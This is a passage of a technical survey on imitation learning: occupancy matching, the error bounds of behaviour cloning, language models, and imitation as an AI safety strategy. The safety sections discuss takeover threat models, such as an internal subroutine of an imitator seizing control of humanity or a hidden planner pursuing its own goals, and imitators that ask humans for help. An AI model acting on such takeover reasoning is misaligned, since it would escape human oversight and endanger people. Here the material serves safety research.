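where the feature vectors φ and ψ are known and only the matrix M is not. The learner estimates M from its runs. It can then calculate the occupancy of any state from a short vector of feature expectations, without estimating millions of shares separately. Each round computes the gradient of the objective, uses it as a reward, adds a bonus for uncertain transitions and takes a small step to improve the policy. The output is a mixed policy that picks one of the policies from all rounds at random.

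If every round uses fresh runs, the number of runs grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. Lin and colleagues also showed how to estimate the current policy's occupancy measure from the runs of earlier policies. Apart from an error that depends on the policy class, this reduces the growth to 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many runs. They extended the result to linear MDPs, a more general class in which each next state has its own unknown vector of coefficients.

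One of their examples is squared distance from the expert's occupancy measure. Their analysis requires the gradient at a state-action pair to depend only on that pair's share, or on a few shares, and squared distance meets this condition. Abbeel and Ng's distance between feature expectations generally does not, because the reward at every pair depends on the feature totals of the whole run. The 2026 result applies more directly to matching full occupancy measures in large problems than to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. In both papers, efficiency depends on features that describe the environment well, and neither theorem covers features that a neural network learns during training.

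### A single run may look nothing like the average

An occupancy measure is an average over infinitely many runs. Mutti and colleagues objected in 2022 that an agent may be used for only a few runs, or just one. For a linear objective this makes no difference, because the expected return of one run equals the return computed from the average. For a convex f, the expected value of f over single runs is at least f of the average, and can be much larger.

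The half-and-half mixture from the 2004 example matches the expert's state shares on average, so it gets a perfect score of zero in the convex MDP. But the state shares in each run are a squared distance of 0.125 from the expert's.

Converting the mixture to a stationary policy helps somewhat. The result is the expert's own policy, whose runs leave A at different times and have a mean squared distance of 0.075 from the expert's average. A third policy stays in A for one step, then switches to B and stays there. Its distance is zero because every run spends exactly 0.75 of its discounted time in A. This policy is not stationary, because it takes different actions in A at steps 0 and 1.

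Scoring single runs therefore causes a new problem for imitation, because the expert varies from run to run and a policy that never varies matches the expert's average better than the expert does. To reproduce this variation, a learner would have to match the distribution of whole runs, which an occupancy measure does not contain.

*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) describes a trade-off between the two objectives. An objective on the average can rank policies in more ways than an objective on single runs, but only the latter can fully rank individual runs. The paper adds that the difference diminishes over an infinite horizon. This is true if a single long run visits all states in the same proportions as the average, as it does when an agent tosses a fair coin at every step and all steps count equally. It is false for the mixture, because half of its runs never leave A. Discounting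 also preserves the difference, since at γ = 0.5 half of the weight is on the first step.

The expected squared distance between the expert and the average over n independent runs of the mixture is 0.125/n, which falls to 0.00125 for 100 runs. Matching the average is therefore reasonable for a fleet of delivery robots whose owner cares about total performance, but less suitable for a passenger who takes one trip. For single runs, *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) proposes planning during the run, so that the agent can take its visits so far into account, which a stationary policy cannot do.

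## From 2010: Copying actions or matching occupancies

Occupancy matching requires more than behaviour cloning, which needs only the recordings. The learner must know the transition probabilities or practise in the environment, and most methods also solve a reinforcement learning problem. From 2010 the main theoretical argument for accepting these requirements was that a cloned policy's errors compound. Later results show that this compounding depends on the learner's policy class, whether the actions are continuous, and how the demonstrations were collected.

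### How the errors of a cloned policy compound

One mistake can take a cloned policy to a state outside the recordings, where it is likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, as a result, the bound on the loss grows with the square of the task's length.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal derivation. Suppose that a run lasts H steps, each worth at most 1, and that the learner departs from the expert's action with probability ε at each step. Its first mistake then comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. In the worst case it never recovers and loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps. The expected loss is

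Hε + (H − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)ᴴ⁻¹ ≤ min(H, H²ε).

With ε = 0.001, this sum is 4.9 for runs of 100 steps, 18.8 for 200 and 368 for 1,000. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the losses would be 0.1, 0.2 and 1.

The flow constraints give the same result for discounted MDPs. Let e be the learner's average action error in the expert's states, that is, the sum of |π(a | s) − π_E(a | s)| over actions, averaged over the expert's state shares. Let Δ be the total difference between the learner's and the expert's state shares. Both start runs in the same way, so their shares can differ only through arrivals, which carry a factor γ. Arrivals differ because the two act differently in the same states, which contributes at most e, and because they were in different states to begin with, which contributes at most Δ. Hence

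Δ ≤ γ(e + Δ), so Δ ≤ γe/(1 − γ).

Adding the action error e, the occupancy measures differ in total by at most e/(1 − γ). If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, the unscaled returns then differ by at most R · e/(1 − γ)². *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) states this bound in terms of total variation. It also notes that the bound grows like √ε when the action error is measured as a KL divergence of ε, in agreement with Syed and Schapire's 2010 analysis, which reduced apprenticeship learning to classification.

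### What matching gains

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) in this bound comes from adding up rewards over time, and the other from drifting into different states. A learner that matches occupancy measures controls the drift directly. If its measure differs from the expert's by a total of δ, the returns differ by at most Rδ/(1 − γ). Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, prove that the error of KL-based cloning grows with 1/(1 − γ)², while the error of GAIL grows with 1/(1 − γ). The quadratic growth for cloning is unavoidable in the worst case, as an example shows.

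With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, two returns can differ by at most 200. A cloned policy that picks the wrong action 0.1 per cent of the time in the expert's states has e = 0.002, and the bound on its loss is 20. If a learner's occupancy measure is within 0.002 of the expert's, the learner loses at most 0.2.

This comparison makes matching look better than it is, because an error of 0.002 is much harder to achieve for a whole occupancy measure than for the actions. Matching the occupancy measure requires a good estimate of how often the expert visits each state, and GAIL must also solve its optimisation problem well. Xu and colleagues state that their result does not mean that GAIL is better overall.

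*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a third option, DAgger, which requires the expert to be available during training. DAgger runs the learner's policy and asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches. Its error grows roughly linearly with the horizon if the expert could recover from any single wrong action with little loss in performance. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, the error again grows quadratically.

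### The number of recordings decides

Ross and Bagnell's quadratic example shows that a learner with an error rate of ε can lose H²ε. It does not prove that cloning needs many demonstrations, since Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning matches the expert perfectly on this example after a single demonstration. They therefore asked how much any learner must lose with N demonstrations.

For a deterministic expert and a finite set of states S, cloning goes wrong only in states missing from the recordings. If the expert is in a given state at step t with probability p, all N recordings miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of meeting that state at step t when the recordings have missed it is therefore p(1 − p)ᴺ, which is largest at p = 1/(N + 1) and always below 0.37/N. Summed over all states, the chance of meeting a missing state at each step is at most about |S|/N. With ε =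 |S|/N, the earlier argument bounds the loss by about |S|H²/N.

No learner can do better in general without knowing the transitions. In Rajaraman and colleagues' worst case, every wrong action leads to a state with no reward and no exit, while the right action leads to a freshly drawn state. Many of these states are so rare that the recordings probably miss them. Asking the expert for help while practising does not reduce the worst-case loss, because only runs that follow the expert's actions throughout are informative.

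Knowing the transitions does help. The simplest approach estimates how often the expert is in each state at each step and matches those frequencies. With N recordings, the total error of the estimate is about √(|S|/N) per step, or H√(|S|/N) over the run. This error grows only linearly with H, but it falls as 1/√N, whereas the loss of cloning falls as 1/N.

Rajaraman and colleagues combined the two in an algorithm called MIMIC-MD. It splits the recordings in half and copies the expert's action in every state that appears in the first half. It then uses the second half to estimate how often the expert visits each state-action pair after leaving those states, and chooses its remaining actions to match these frequencies. Only a small part of the distribution is left to match, so the loss is at most about |S|H√H/N, or H√(|S|/N) if that is smaller.

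The table gives these rates for 100 states and 100 steps, without their constant factors. The largest possible loss is 100.

| Recordings | Cloning | Matching estimated shares | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Plain matching has a better guarantee than cloning up to about |S|H² recordings, which is a million here, and cloning has the better one beyond that. MIMIC-MD's guarantee is at least as good as either for any number of recordings, but its optimisation problem involves polynomials of degree H in the policy's action probabilities, and such problems generally take too long to solve exactly. The improved rate also assumes a deterministic expert.

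### Correct actions with the wrong frequencies

Rajaraman and colleagues suspected that ordinary matching wastes information, because it may choose a different action from the expert's even in a state where the recordings show what the expert does. In *ROIL*, Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that LPAL and GAIL can fail to recover a deterministic expert's policy even when the data show the correct action in every state.

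Suppose the expert in the two-state example always stays where it is. The data contain one demonstration for each state, "stay" in A and "stay" in B. Cloning copies both and recovers the expert's policy exactly. A matching method also takes the data as evidence that the expert spends half its time in A and half in B, although an expert that starts in A and always stays there never reaches B. Doko and colleagues drop LPAL's requirement that the feature weights be non-negative, so with one feature per state-action pair, their version of LPAL minimises the largest absolute difference from the data's shares. The best achievable shares are 0.5 for staying in A, 0.25 for switching in A and 0.25 for staying in B. The resulting policy leaves A with probability 1/3 at each step, although no demonstration leaves A. Minimising GAIL's Jensen-Shannon divergence instead gives a probability of leaving A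 of about 0.26.

Their own example is a variant of this one. Staying in A fails with a small probability ε, B has no exit, and runs start in A with probability 1 − ε. The expert always tries to stay in A, so its share of time there is

(1 − γ)(1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which is 0.91 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001. (The formula printed in the paper violates the flow constraints, but the conclusion holds with this one when ε is small.) One demonstration per state again suggests a share of 0.5. Both LPAL and GAIL find a policy that spends about half its time in A, by deliberately switching to B in just under 1 per cent of its steps there. If the reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, the apprentice earns about 0.5 and the expert 0.91. Adding more demonstrations in the same proportions changes nothing.

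Such data are common. A teacher may concentrate on difficult situations, demonstrations may be separate snapshots instead of full runs, and the expert may have started from different states than the learner will.

Doko and colleagues' remedy is ROIL (Robust Offline Imitation Learning), which uses the recorded actions but ignores how often each state appears. It keeps every policy that takes the recorded action in each recorded state. In the occupancy polytope, this means setting d(s, a) = 0 for all other actions in those states. These constraints are linear, so the remaining set is still convex, and it contains a deterministic expert's occupancy measure.

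ROIL then chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall, where the worst case covers every expert in this set and every admissible reward. If the absolute values of the k feature weights sum to at most 1, the worst reward always puts all its weight on one feature, with a plus or a minus sign. This leaves 2k rewards to check. For each reward w, the algorithm computes b(w), the highest return of any expert in the set, and a final linear program finds

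the smallest t such that t ≥ b(w) − (the learner's return under w), for all 2k rewards.

The solution is a Chebyshev centre, a point that minimises the distance to the furthest point of the set. If the data cover every state, the set contains only the expert's occupancy measure, so ROIL recovers the expert's policy.

Ignoring the frequencies has a drawback too, since they can contain useful evidence about the expert. Suppose that one action in the start state leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, and that all the recordings come from the good state. The frequencies are evidence that the expert takes the first action, but ROIL ignores them and chooses the two actions equally often. Doko and colleagues therefore offer an extension that also requires the learner's feature totals to be close to those in the data. This restores a guarantee like LPAL's when the data's frequencies are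 reliable, though someone still has to judge whether they are.

In tests on a 40 by 40 gridworld with up to 10,000 demonstrated state-action pairs, LPAL performed very well when the states came from the expert's own runs. When they came from a random walk and the expert supplied only the actions, LPAL and GAIL did badly, and more data did not reliably help. ROIL worked well in both cases, although it was overcautious with little data. The tests used small environments with known features, and ROIL requires known transition probabilities.

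### Cloning with log loss

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) further weakened the case for matching by analysing cloning with logarithmic loss. This loss, which practitioners already used widely, sums −ln π(a | s) over the recorded pairs. The older analysis counted wrong actions one step at a time.

The probability of a recorded run is the product of its start probability, its transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Only the last of these depend on the policy, so minimising log loss means choosing the policy that makes the recorded runs as a whole most probable. By a standard result on maximum likelihood, with probability at least 1 − δ,

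D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n,

where n is the number of recordings and Π is the set of policies the learner can choose from. D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions of whole runs, the sum of (√p − √q)² over all runs. The length of the runs does not appear in this bound.

The next step turns it into a bound on returns. Suppose that the expert is deterministic and that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R. The learner can lose reward only in runs where it would choose a different action from the expert at least once. Foster and colleagues show that the probability of such a disagreement is the same whichever of the two is in control. A run without disagreement consists of the same transitions and the same actions in both cases, so both give it the same probability. The learner's drift into unfamiliar states therefore adds nothing to the probability,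 which is at most 4D². With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

8R · ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = H and the bound grows linearly with the horizon. The bound does not grow with the horizon if the total reward for a run is at most 1, as when the only reward is for finishing the task.

This is consistent with the lower bound of |S|H²/N, because ln|Π| can contain the second factor of H. A learner with one rule for all steps has ln|Π| = |S| ln|A|. Rajaraman and colleagues allow a different rule at every step, which gives ln|Π| = H|S| ln|A|. With 100 states, 4 actions, 100 steps and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 takes about 114,000 recordings with a single rule and about 11 million with a different rule at every step. Most practical policies are neural networks that use the same parameters throughout a run, so they resemble the single-rule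 case.

For such policies, Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the linear growth in general. Their worst case has only two states, two actions and two candidate policies, and it applies even if the learner can question the expert and knows the transition probabilities. This removes the old general argument for matching, but only under certain assumptions:

- The set Π contains the expert's policy.
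- The steps of a run share parameters, so that ln|Π| does not grow with H.
- The expert is deterministic. With a random expert and rewards at every step, the loss can be as large as about H√(ln|Π|/n), so the number of recordings must again grow with H².

Interaction can also help in particular problems. In one two-step example, the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule, but a simple second action corrects any mistake. A learner that can question the expert only needs to learn the correction, whereas a learner that only has recordings must learn the complicated rule.

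Foster and colleagues tested the theory with neural-network experts and gave the learner the same architecture, so that it could represent the expert. The loss did not grow with the horizon on a simulated walker or the Atari game Beamrider, and it grew only mildly in a driving task. In a fourth task, the learner had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. The loss increased with the length of the sequence, and so did the size of the expert network's weights, which suggests that longer sequences needed a more complex policy.

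A bound that does not grow with the horizon can still be large. In Ho and Ermon's experiments on a simulated walker, GAIL did far better than cloning with only four demonstrations. Practice in the environment can still help a great deal when demonstrations are this few.

### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues count any difference in action as a disagreement. This works for pressing one of four buttons but not for turning a steering wheel, since a learner almost never chooses exactly the expert's angle. The learner therefore disagrees with the expert in practically every run, which makes the bound useless.

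Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a smooth deterministic learner's errors during execution can exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor exponential in H. This can happen even in systems where the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, with or without the expert's control.

Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and gives the learner too little data to tell which one it is in. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate the expert. Any smooth policy that imitates well therefore destabilises one of the systems. If deviations grow by 10 per cent per step, for example, an initial error of 0.001 becomes almost 14 after 100 steps.

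The result depends on the form of the learner's policy, not on the training method, so it also applies to inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction and to occupancy matching from stored expert data. A learner that knows the transitions can avoid it, at least in principle, but the known procedures may require too much computation.

There are other ways round the problem:

- With action chunking, the policy commits to several actions at a time.
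- A diffusion policy generates actions from random noise, and can represent more complicated distributions than a fixed bell curve around one action.
- If the expert's controls stabilise the system and the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the expert's usual path, plain cloning works.

In a simulation of the difficult system, a diffusion policy did better than standard cloning, and executing four or eight actions at a time improved it further. In the long run, however, all the learned policies had larger errors than applying no control or random control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable without control, no method can avoid exponential growth in error from the expert's recordings alone. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore argues for changing how policies act and how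 people collect the data, since a better training procedure cannot solve the problem.

These are worst cases. The walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, and its error did not grow with the horizon.

### Experts the learner cannot represent

The assumption that Π contains the expert's policy fails when the expert sees things that the learner cannot, or follows a rule too complicated for the learner's network. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) explains that the remaining error depends only on the expert and Π, so neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it. The algorithm can still determine how much this error grows over a run.

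How fast the lost reward grows depends on how we measure the misfit. Foster and colleagues show that if the best available policy differs from a deterministic expert's in a fraction ε of steps, standard cloning may lose about RHε, which is the old quadratic growth when R = H. If ε is instead the χ²-divergence, a stricter measure that compares the distributions of whole runs, log-loss cloning loses only about Rε. However, the χ²-divergence can be infinite even when the two distributions are otherwise very similar.

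Interaction can help here. According to *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025), recent work proves that a local search over policies accumulates less error than cloning if the learner can restart from states in the expert's data. For learners with only recordings, the same paper replaces the assumption about the expert's policy with one about the structure of the environment. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) considers a learner whose environment differs from the expert's. It measures misfit by the probability that the best available policy departs from the expert at least once in a run, using the higher of the two environments' probabilities. It reports that its guarantees weaken gradually as this probability rises.

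### Language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an MDP. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The transitions are therefore known exactly, and only one path leads to each state.

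Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example texts by minimising the log loss of each next token, which is behaviour cloning. In this MDP it is also a form of distribution matching. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the forward KL divergence between the source's distribution P_E and the model's distribution P is

KL(P_E ‖ P) = E_E[ln P_E(text)] − E_E[Σ ln π(token | text so far)],

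where E_E is an average over texts from the source. The first term does not depend on the model, and the second, including its minus sign, is the expected log loss. Minimising one therefore minimises the other.

The same holds for occupancy measures. In most MDPs, the forward KL divergence between two occupancy measures includes a term for the states, which a learner cannot calculate without knowing the transitions. Here a state is a sequence of earlier tokens, so that term consists of the errors on those tokens. The total is the same sum as before, with the error on the token at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The occupancy measure also determines the probability of every complete text, so two policies with the same occupancy measure cannot produce different kinds of runs, as they can in the two-state example.

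Other divergences require samples from the model. Reverse KL, for example, is an average over texts the model generates, so training needs new samples and a way to estimate their probability under the source. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates the text and a stronger teacher model provides these probabilities. When the source is a collection of human writing, no such probabilities exist, so the learner has to estimate a reward or train a discriminator instead. Wulfmeier and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

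Whether the extra samples are worthwhile again depends on whether the model can represent the source. If it can, Foster and colleagues' bound applies, so on any measure that scores text quality from 0 to 1, the model's average is at most the Hellinger distance D below the source's. The bound on D does not depend on the text's length. But a limited model probably cannot represent its source if it is trained on text from the whole internet or on the output of a much stronger teacher.

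In that case, choosing the model with the lowest log loss can select the wrong one. Suppose that texts are 1,000 tokens long. The first model is exactly right except on one text in 10,000, where it has an extra loss of 1 at every token. Its average extra loss is 1,000/10,000 = 0.1 per text. The second is slightly wrong everywhere, with an extra loss of 0.00009 per token, or 0.09 per text. The second model has the lower log loss, but its squared Hellinger distance from the source is about 0.045, compared with at most 0.0002 for the first.

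Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this effect can grow with the length of the text. If the best available model has a squared distance of ε² from the source, next-token prediction may return one with a squared distance of order Hε², even when no model gives extremely small probabilities. Without that condition, the result can be arbitrarily bad. They then looked for methods with a better factor than H:

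| Method | Factor by which the best model's squared distance can grow |
|---|---|
| Modified log loss, using the source's token probabilities | About H |
| Any sum of separate losses for each token | At least of order H |
| A min-max estimator, regardless of computing time | A constant |
| A polynomial-time method for simple models with two possible tokens | H/K, for any fixed K |

The third row shows that the example texts contain enough information to avoid the growth, but this information is hard to extract. Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor very far below H for a simplified class of language models with fixed features. The method in the last row takes longer as K increases.

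The limit in the second row also applies to the token-by-token losses of online imitation algorithms. On-policy distillation with such a loss trains the student on its own mistakes, but in the worst case the factor of H remains.

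## From 2015: Imitation as a way to keep AI systems within human behaviour

Cloning and matching both aim to produce an agent that behaves as the demonstrator does, and from 2015 some researchers proposed such agents as a route to safe AI. A designer who writes a reward function has to list everything that matters, and an agent that maximises the reward may sacrifice whatever the list omits. An imitator needs no list, because the demonstrator's behaviour already reflects what matters. For example, an agent that imitates a driver who slows down near schools can learn to do the same without a reward for it.

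### A guarantee for preferences nobody wrote down

An agent with the same occupancy measure as a trusted human earns the same return as that human under every reward function. This includes rewards for courtesy or for obeying the law, provided the state and action include the information those rewards depend on.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed this idea on his blog about AI control. *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, an Arbital copy of one of his posts, distinguishes a liberal version from a conservative one. A liberal learner infers the expert's goals and pursues them, perhaps by very different means. A conservative learner tries to do at least as well as the expert under every preference in some large class, which in effect forces it to imitate the expert. Syed's result about pairs of opposite features is a formal counterpart.

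Christiano preferred the conservative version because he did not trust inferred values as a basis for judging policies very different from the expert's. He also expected its failures to be mild, since a poor imitator is unlikely to pursue a goal opposed to the human's. He expected the difficulty to be getting the imitator to perform well, whereas with most approaches to controlling AI it is keeping behaviour as intended while abilities grow.

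### The imitator and the classifier

In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes the 2004 max-margin algorithm as a contest between a classifier and an imitator. The classifier looks for a rule that separates the human from every policy found so far, and the imitator looks for a policy that the rule labels as human. Abbeel and Ng call the rule a reward function, but it only has to distinguish the human from those policies. Christiano also wanted to see the support vector machine replaced with neural networks, which is close to what GAIL did in 2016.

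Abbeel and Ng assume that their agent can optimise any reward in the class as well as the human can. Christiano asked what happens without this assumption. Suppose that a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, but the agent cannot learn to do this. The classifier may learn to label any player who collects a star as human. An agent trained to get stars may then score very few points, even if it could have scored as many as the human.

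An example with two features shows when this happens. Suppose the features are the score and the rate of collecting stars, both between 0 and 1, and the human averages 0.8 on each. If the agent can never collect a star, the nearest achievable point still has a score of 0.8, and Abbeel and Ng's mixed policy would find it. But once the scores match, the remaining reward is for stars alone, so a policy trained only on that reward gains nothing by scoring. The mixture's score also falls if the agent can collect some stars only by giving up much of its score. Suppose it can reach a score of 1 with no stars, or a star rate of 0.5 with a score of 0. The mixture nearest to the human then has a score of 0.52 and a star rate of 0.24.

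Christiano's remedy is to change the demonstrations. The human inspects the classifier's rule, sees that it identifies humans by their collecting stars, and plays well without collecting them. The classifier then learns a new rule, and the process repeats. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he describes the abilities this can teach as the "intersection" of the two players' abilities. The method fails if some rule divides the ways of doing the task into "human" and "AI" groups such that the human cannot learn to succeed in any of the "AI" ways and the AI cannot learn to succeed in any of the "human" ways. For example, if one can only walk and the other can only crawl, they share no way of moving. The human must also understand the classifier well enough to know which behaviour it would label as the AI's.

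Christiano made a sharper case against naive copying in *Against mimicry*, published on Arbital. In his example, a human stacks blocks in 3 seconds and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. A robot needs 10 seconds to succeed, but it can fail almost exactly as the human does. By many measures of similarity, the robot therefore imitates the human best by failing every time.

The distances from the 2016 framework show this when there are three possible outcomes: fast success, slow success and failure. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 1.19 if the robot always fails and 1.32 if it succeeds slowly 95 per cent of the time. Total variation is 0.95 in both cases. Reverse KL is 3.0 if the robot always fails and infinite if it ever succeeds slowly. Wasserstein distance is smaller for slow success than for failure if the designer places slow success closer to fast success than failure is. To do that, the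 designer has to know that success matters more than speed, and imitation was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

### Going beyond human ability

Christiano accepted that an imitator trained with Abbeel and Ng's method can be no better than its teacher. The method also reproduces every quirk that the features can measure. But he argued that the teacher may use AI. A chess player could demonstrate moves with the help of assistants that evaluate positions and point out key considerations. A new system learns to imitate the assisted player, then becomes an assistant itself and helps to produce better demonstrations. He thought this process could in principle go far past human level, but called it a big open question whether it could make full use of an AI's abilities.

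Christiano thought the main problem was that imitating a person is often harder than reaching the same goal by other means. In some domains, the process would also reduce to ordinary reinforcement learning with a costly human in the loop. Another problem is that the guarantee is now relative to the assisted human, who may act on bad advice from an assistant.

Imitation may also fail to capture how people improve. A person can work on a new problem for months and get better at it, whereas a model trained on recordings reproduces what the person could do when the recordings were made. Further training by other methods could give the model this ability, but may also change its behaviour in ways that imitation no longer limits.

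### Whether a good imitation of a human is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had such control. An AI that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human and easy to tell apart from one.

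This is less reassuring for situations that no human has been in. Nobody has had the opportunity to take total control, so the absence of attempts is little evidence of what people would do if they had it. Contributors to the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* raised a similar concern that humans may be unsafe in extreme circumstances and their imitations would be too. Occupancy matching does not resolve this concern, because it places no restriction on behaviour in states the expert never enters.

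An imitator might also be unsafe because of how it works internally. The post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a flexible model biased towards simple explanations would predict human decisions by approximating the planning behind them. The model would then contain a planner, which might pursue goals of its own.

Cohen and Hutter reject six arguments that an internal process could take over an imitator. In one of these, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that accurate prediction requires choosing where to direct attention. A subroutine that makes these choices would aim at accuracy, and its best strategy could be to gain control over humanity first. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subroutine would need a model in which its choices affect the outside world. They argue that a simpler model, in which its choices affect only the current computation, fits all its experience equally well,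 so the subroutine would have no reason to look for another. Both arguments depend on what a very capable learner would find simple, and no experiment has tested either claim.

### What a small mismatch still allows

Even if a perfect match is safe, a real learner achieves only an approximate one. Suppose that the normalised occupancy measures of learner and expert differ by 0.01 in total variation, and that γ = 0.99. For any set of state-action pairs, the learner's share of time then exceeds the expert's by at most 0.01. Dividing by 1 − γ converts shares into expected discounted visits, so the learner may make up to

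0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1

more expected discounted visit to a disastrous state than the expert.

Even a single visit to a state can be unacceptable. The first step of a run has a weight of exactly 0.01, so a car could hit a pedestrian at the first step of every run, then drive just as the expert would, and stay within the limit. Later steps have less weight, so a collision at step 500 of every run adds only 0.00007 to the mismatch.

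A permanent disaster, such as the wreck in the earlier example, counts for more because it takes up the rest of the run. The limit then allows 1 run in 100 to be wrecked from the start. But it also allows every run to end in a wreck at step 459 or later, because the remaining steps have a total weight of less than 0.01.

The bounds on lost return do not help, because they rely on no single reward or penalty being very large. If ordinary steps earn between 0 and 1 and a disaster has a reward of -10,000, the bounds allow a loss of about 10,000, while the largest possible return is 100. Testing is also slow, since it would take about 3 million runs without a disaster to show with 95 per cent confidence that disasters happen in fewer than one run in a million.

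Some distances restrict rare disasters more tightly than others. The table gives the largest share of time a learner can spend in disastrous states under each of three limits. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the sum of (d − d_E)²/d_E over all pairs.

| Limit | Expert's share is one in a million | Expert's share is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reverse KL of 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0 |
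| χ² of 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The three limits differ in how hard they are to meet, and only the last two rule out anything the expert never does. But a learner has to estimate these divergences from samples, and a disaster that appears in neither set of samples does not change the estimates.

Matching features does not protect a feature that is not on the list. In the two-state example, leaving B could be a disaster. The expert never leaves B, but the coin-tosser makes an expected 0.25 discounted exits from it while matching the expert's state shares. The same problem arises when a classifier cannot detect a difference, or when the recorded state leaves out the pedestrian. A pure imitator still has no incentive to push the missing feature to an extreme, unlike an agent that could gain reward by doing so.

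### An imitator that asks for help

One way to handle rare situations is to keep the human available. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an imitator that acts in a single run with no resets, where any mistake may be permanent. The environment and the demonstrator may both be random and depend on the whole history.

The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and a prior probability for each. It updates these probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it ranks the candidates by probability and keeps every one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these candidates assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to act instead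 with the remaining probability.

Suppose two candidates remain. One brakes with probability 0.9 and swerves with probability 0.1, while the other brakes with probability 0.6 and swerves with probability 0.4. The imitator brakes with probability 0.6, swerves with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3.

If the true demonstrator is among the remaining candidates, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action than the demonstrator would be. If the imitator asks the demonstrator to act with probability θ, the total probability that either of them takes a given action is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's probability of taking it. An action that the demonstrator never takes therefore has probability zero.

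Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks less and less often. If w is the prior probability of the true model and |A| the number of actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

s = |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³.

The true model stays on the shortlist throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. Their final theorem concerns a bad event that has probability p within t steps if the demonstrator acts alone. With the imitator in charge, the probability that this event happens while the true model stays on the shortlist is at most

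t²s / [ln(t²s/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / (3p^(1/3)))]³.

This bound falls to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, w = 0.5, α = 0.005 and t = 1,000, s is 960 million, and the bound drops below 1 only when p is smaller than about 10^(−43,000). In practice, the theorem protects only against things the demonstrator would never do, not things done very rarely. It also leaves a chance of up to α/w, here 1 per cent, that the true model drops off the shortlist. Reducing that chance to one in a million would make s a trillion times larger.

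The theorem needs three assumptions. The list of candidates must contain the true demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. The designer must set α below w without knowing w. And an action must have the same consequences whoever chooses it.

The toy example did much better than the bounds suggest. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop fitting their tastes. The imitator chose among about half a million candidate models. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs. However, the candidates included the true demonstrator, which is the least realistic assumption, and the example does not test what happens when that assumption fails.

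In the later *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the agent instead maximises the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A product is appropriate because small risks accumulate. A 99.9 per cent chance of safety at each of 1,000 steps leaves only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Over long horizons, both the gap between the agent and its human mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help should shrink to zero.

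*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adds a rule to an existing learning algorithm. The agent follows the algorithm in states close to those it has already asked about, and asks for help elsewhere. The rule replaces the list of candidate models with a measure of distance between states, so the designer again has to decide which states count as similar.

### Staying close to a trusted policy while seeking reward

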